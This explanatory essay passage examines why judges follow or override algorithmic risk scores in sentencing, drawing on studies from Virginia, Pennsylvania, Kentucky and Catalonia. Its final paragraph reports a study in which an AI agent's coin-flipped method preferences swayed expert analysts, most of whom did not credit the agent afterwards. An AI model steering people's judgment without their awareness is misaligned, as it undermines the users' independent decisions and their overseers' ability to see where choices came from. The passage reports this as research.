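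*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2021), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, is one of the main studies of the effects of Virginia's risk instrument for sentencing. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes the research as showing that young people would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the instrument. But judges systematically departed from it, which limited both its potential harms and benefits. They also differed widely in how closely they followed it and in what they thought of it.

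Cases involving young offenders show why overrides are hard to evaluate. Youth predicts reoffending, so a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may be releasing someone with a high risk. Her override looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime. But she may have judged the risk correctly and been lenient anyway because she thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old.

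Even when preventing crime is the only aim, some overrides are easier to evaluate from court records than others. A judge who releases someone against the instrument's recommendation can later check whether he was arrested, but if she jails someone the instrument would have released, she can't tell whether jail prevented a crime or he wouldn't have committed one anyway.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

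Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. Almost all of them ignored it. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. The state sentencing commission's data also show that judges did not change how often they ordered the reports that the tool was meant to help them decide when to order.

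However, these judges never saw the score or the risk category, which the commission decided to withhold after years of public criticism. The instrument adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, giving a total from 0 to 18, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk. The sentencing form is marked "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, which suggests that the judge order a fuller report, and "NA" for everyone else.

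The same words could therefore mean that a man was unusually safe or unusually dangerous. A judge who thought his risk was 60% couldn't tell whether to raise or lower that estimate, or by how much. The interviews are better evidence of how courts adopt an instrument than of how judges respond to a risk estimate.

The most common reason for ignoring the tool was that judges didn't find it useful. They already had settled habits about ordering reports. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases, and others almost never. Nearly half said the reports themselves weren't helpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Getting one could also take 60 days or more, which might keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer.

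Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county had such a tool, and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but its staff said the pandemic had disrupted the information campaign.

Judges also had broader objections to risk assessment. About half worried that it ignored a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or preferred to rely on their own experience. One judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But judges usually raised these objections later, when Pruss asked about concerns. A small majority supported using risk assessment at some stage of a case, but even judges who were enthusiastic about other instruments found this one of little use. Over half wanted different information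 at sentencing, such as how various sentences affect reoffending.

Pruss concludes that judges ignored the tool mainly because of how the courts worked and how the commission had designed and publicised it, rather than because they distrusted algorithms. The evidence fits, but people don't always know or admit why they ignore something. Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, and some refused because they knew too little about the tool. Those who took part were therefore probably more interested and better informed than most judges, which makes their neglect of the tool more striking.

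### Why might professionals resist a score?

**Professionals may have information that the instrument lacks.** In Dane County, the judge read an account of the arrest and could hear about the defendant's family and job. A judge with this information might sensibly give the score less weight than an online worker who has only a short profile. In Allegheny County, call workers could check the original records when the displayed scores were wrong. Their example shows that extra information can help people make good decisions to override a score.

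The Catalan results fit this explanation too. Practitioners who saw only the instrument's inputs were more willing to revise than online workers, perhaps because they had no information that the instrument lacked. But the experiment also removed the consequences of a wrong decision and all the other duties of the job, so it can't show which of these mattered. A direct test, which none of these court studies ran, would randomly give some judges the full file and others only the facts that the instrument uses, then compare how far each group moved towards the same score.

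**They may have other legal aims.** This explanation has more evidence. Fogliato and colleagues found that the seriousness of an offence strongly affected real sentences but had little to do with re-arrest. Most of the judges Pruss interviewed said a defendant's statistical risk of reoffending was not central to their sentencing decisions, except for sex crimes. Leniency towards young people in Virginia is also consistent with this explanation.

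A gap between prediction and decision also appeared among the online workers in Green and Chen's loan experiment, so it can arise without professional training. That result doesn't show how much of judges' resistance comes from their legal duties.

Judges are accountable for what happens after their decisions. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases a man who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that a man she jailed would have done no harm. This could explain why Kentucky's judges rejected so many recommendations for release. If so, judges would also resist low scores more than high ones. Fogliato and colleagues' online participants did the same, although they were not accountable to the public.

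Accountability could also lead judges to follow the score. A judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame if things go wrong, and the Catalan psychologists feared that judges would prefer the score to their reports. None of these studies varied whether judges had to answer publicly for their decisions, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

**Professionals may distrust the instrument or see it as a threat.** In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people who said they trusted the instrument moved their predictions further towards its score, but trust was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the movement. Pruss describes ethnographic research in which Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed police officers and legal professionals at work. Some officers and professionals felt that new predictive tools could be used to monitor them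 or limit their discretion, and they responded by dragging their feet or manipulating the data. The Catalan practitioners who adjusted RisCanvi's items did something similar, but they described it as correcting the score.

Judges in Pennsylvania may have made little use of the tool because they didn't know about it or because it didn't give them useful information. Fear of monitoring is a weaker explanation, because the tool had no monitoring function and most judges accepted the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more. A court could test the first two explanations cheaply by randomly assigning some judges to receive training or a clearer form.

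Professionals don't always resist, however. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* reported a trial in which 50 analysts used an AI agent from Anthropic to study data and make a policy recommendation. At four points, the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so their expertise didn't prevent the agent from influencing them. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, when the agent disagreed with a preference that an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they later justified their choices. These choices had no known right answer, so following the agent wasn't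 necessarily a mistake. Unlike a risk score, the agent also gave arguments and did much of the analysts' work. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.069), and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.
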